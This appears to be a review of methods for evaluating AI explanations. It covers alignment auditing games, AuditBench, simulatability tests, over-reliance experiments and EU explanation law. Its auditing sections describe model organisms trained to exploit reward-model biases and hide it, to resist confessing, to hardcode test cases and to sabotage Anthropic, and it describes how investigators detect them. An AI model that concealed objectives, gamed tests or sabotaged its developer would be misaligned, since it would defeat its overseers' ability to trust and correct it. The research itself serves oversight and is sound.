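In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it. The best-known example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their version of that game's model, which is based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

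An investigator who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win the game, she must discover that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them. The game therefore tests whether a method can find a common cause of many odd outputs.

Three of four human teams succeeded in the original game. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others also had access to its internals and training data. One team is too few to show how much that access mattered. People who have learned the answer cannot play again, but the automated investigators described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can repeat the game many times. Single runs succeeded 13 percent of the time and often failed because the agent fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.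 Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too optimistic for other models.

Searching the training data and using a sparse autoencoder were key to winning. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one trained without the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly as a way to search for those documents.

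Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. The table shows how each tool affected the investigator's success at finding the root cause.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
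|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| All stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| First stage only, with the invented study | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without access to the training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found a reference to known reward model biases. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than agents with access to only the first stage's data, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there.

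The comparison is uneven because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study. An activation may have led the verbalizer to mention the study without containing that information itself. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but it weakens the claim that the description explains a particular output.

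The team also chose a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Bazzani and Mossing have since extended NLAs to use several layers and positions, which could make this choice less important. The extensions improved results on tests of finding hidden knowledge and catching silent fabrications.

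Claude Opus 4.6 graded the investigators' reports. The researchers added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, then adjusted the grading instructions until the grades matched human judgments on 22 reports. The rule is reasonable, but it favors tools that provide such evidence. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found.

### Fourteen hidden behaviors in 56 models

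Results from a test with only one planted fault may depend on that fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behavior, it trained some models on documents that describe the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrate it. It also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

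The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any matched the planted behavior. Each result below comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
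| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Their advantage came largely from a second language model that wrote varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat. Agents did not use plain text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

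The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How they planted the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Good answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad answers | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Good and bad answers | −3.8 points |

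These averages include some large gains. For one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the behavior in 15. None of the internal tools helped to find a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's next message did help, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

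A tool can show the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features in it for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agents after false leads. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped interpretability agents. These results measure the tool and the investigator together, because a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

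### From planted faults to real ones

The planted behavior may be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models met criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the control, Qwen3-14B, had to exceed 20 percentage points. An investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may have a poor tool, or there may be little to find. The choice of control suggests that the 13 models were AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, not the Llama models behind the results above.

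Planted behaviors can also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually in ordinary training may be more spread out. Some tests give the tool further help. In one setup described in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the tool reads the difference between the altered model's activations and those of the original, but an auditor may have no fault-free original. The reported score is also the highest across several layers, and an auditor can't pick the best layer without knowing the answer.

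*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results on models with planted faults strongly depend on how researchers trained the models. The AuditBench averages support this, since internal tools helped with models trained one way and slightly hurt with models trained in other ways. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like real ones.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two. Guessing by coin flip would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide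 what they were doing, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

### Predicting what a model will do

Auditing games test whether an explanation leads to a hidden cause. A simulatability test asks something more ordinary, namely whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's output:

gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

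In Yin and Neubig's test, the gain from contrastive attribution was about 4 percentage points, and with only ten participants even that is uncertain.

A test that asks readers to predict a model's output from an explanation is too easy if the explanation gives away the output. A reader who sees "the heavier ball has more inertia, so the answer is C" can predict C without learning anything about the model. Asking readers to predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as one with the balls' weights swapped, avoids this problem.

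*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the idea to interpretability tools, with a language model as the reader. One agent predicts the target model's behavior with the tool, another predicts it without, and the difference is the tool's score. This makes large comparisons practical. But a language model can read thousands of words of noisy descriptions that a person couldn't, so a high score doesn't show that the tool would help people. According to the paper, gains on planted behaviors also may not carry over to natural ones.

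### Decisions and over-reliance

People often read an explanation to decide whether to accept an answer. A good explanation should lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

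Whether this kind of effect helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right answers that people accept from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40 to 60 percent:

| Model's accuracy | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

With the better model, a study that reported only the overall result would find that explanations help, even though they reduce the share of wrong answers people catch from 60 to 40 percent. Studies therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

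An earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found the same problem in fact-checking. Its 80 participants judged claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. The explanations saved time and led to similar accuracy overall, but people trusted wrong explanations too much. Showing an argument for each side reduced this over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with search results. The experiment used an older, weaker model. Stronger models make fewer errors, but their wrong explanations may be harder to recognize.

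Most explanations in such experiments are text that the model wrote to justify its answer, so the results are evidence about plausible explanations, not about how people would respond to an attribution graph or a solver's proof. The results also show why trust ratings are a poor measure. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust partly as users' willingness to believe a system's conclusions, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also increase that willingness.

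There is much less evidence for symbolic explanations. Stan found few human studies in the work he reviewed and recommends including users or auditors in tests of high-stakes systems. This gap matters because the main argument for rules and proofs is that people can read them. Someone who can read a rule may still miss a wrong quantifier in it, and few researchers have tested whether people notice such errors.

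### What European law asks for

Some people have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on February 27, 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy.

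The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

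Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

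The right to an explanation in Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed duties for high-risk systems, and the first of the new dates is December 2, 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 86, so the article's start date may not have moved. It is less clear whether people can use the right before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

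Rerunning the system with changed data comes closest, of the methods in the earlier sections, to what the Court described. A lender could check on the actual system that an application would have succeeded with an income 200 euros higher, and report that. This explanation is short and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But it covers only the changes the lender tried, so the lender would also have to describe the general procedure. If the system applies explicit rules, the derivation of its decision could supply that description, provided someone has checked the facts and symbols used in it.

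An attribution score can help to choose which data to vary, but it does not measure how large a change would reverse the decision. A circuit graph would usually be too complex for the applicant, though an expert might use one in a dispute. For Article 86, a log can show what the system recommended and when an official saw it, but the official would have to explain how much the recommendation influenced them. A chain of thought is the easiest of these to read, but a company that simply forwarded one could give the applicant a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.
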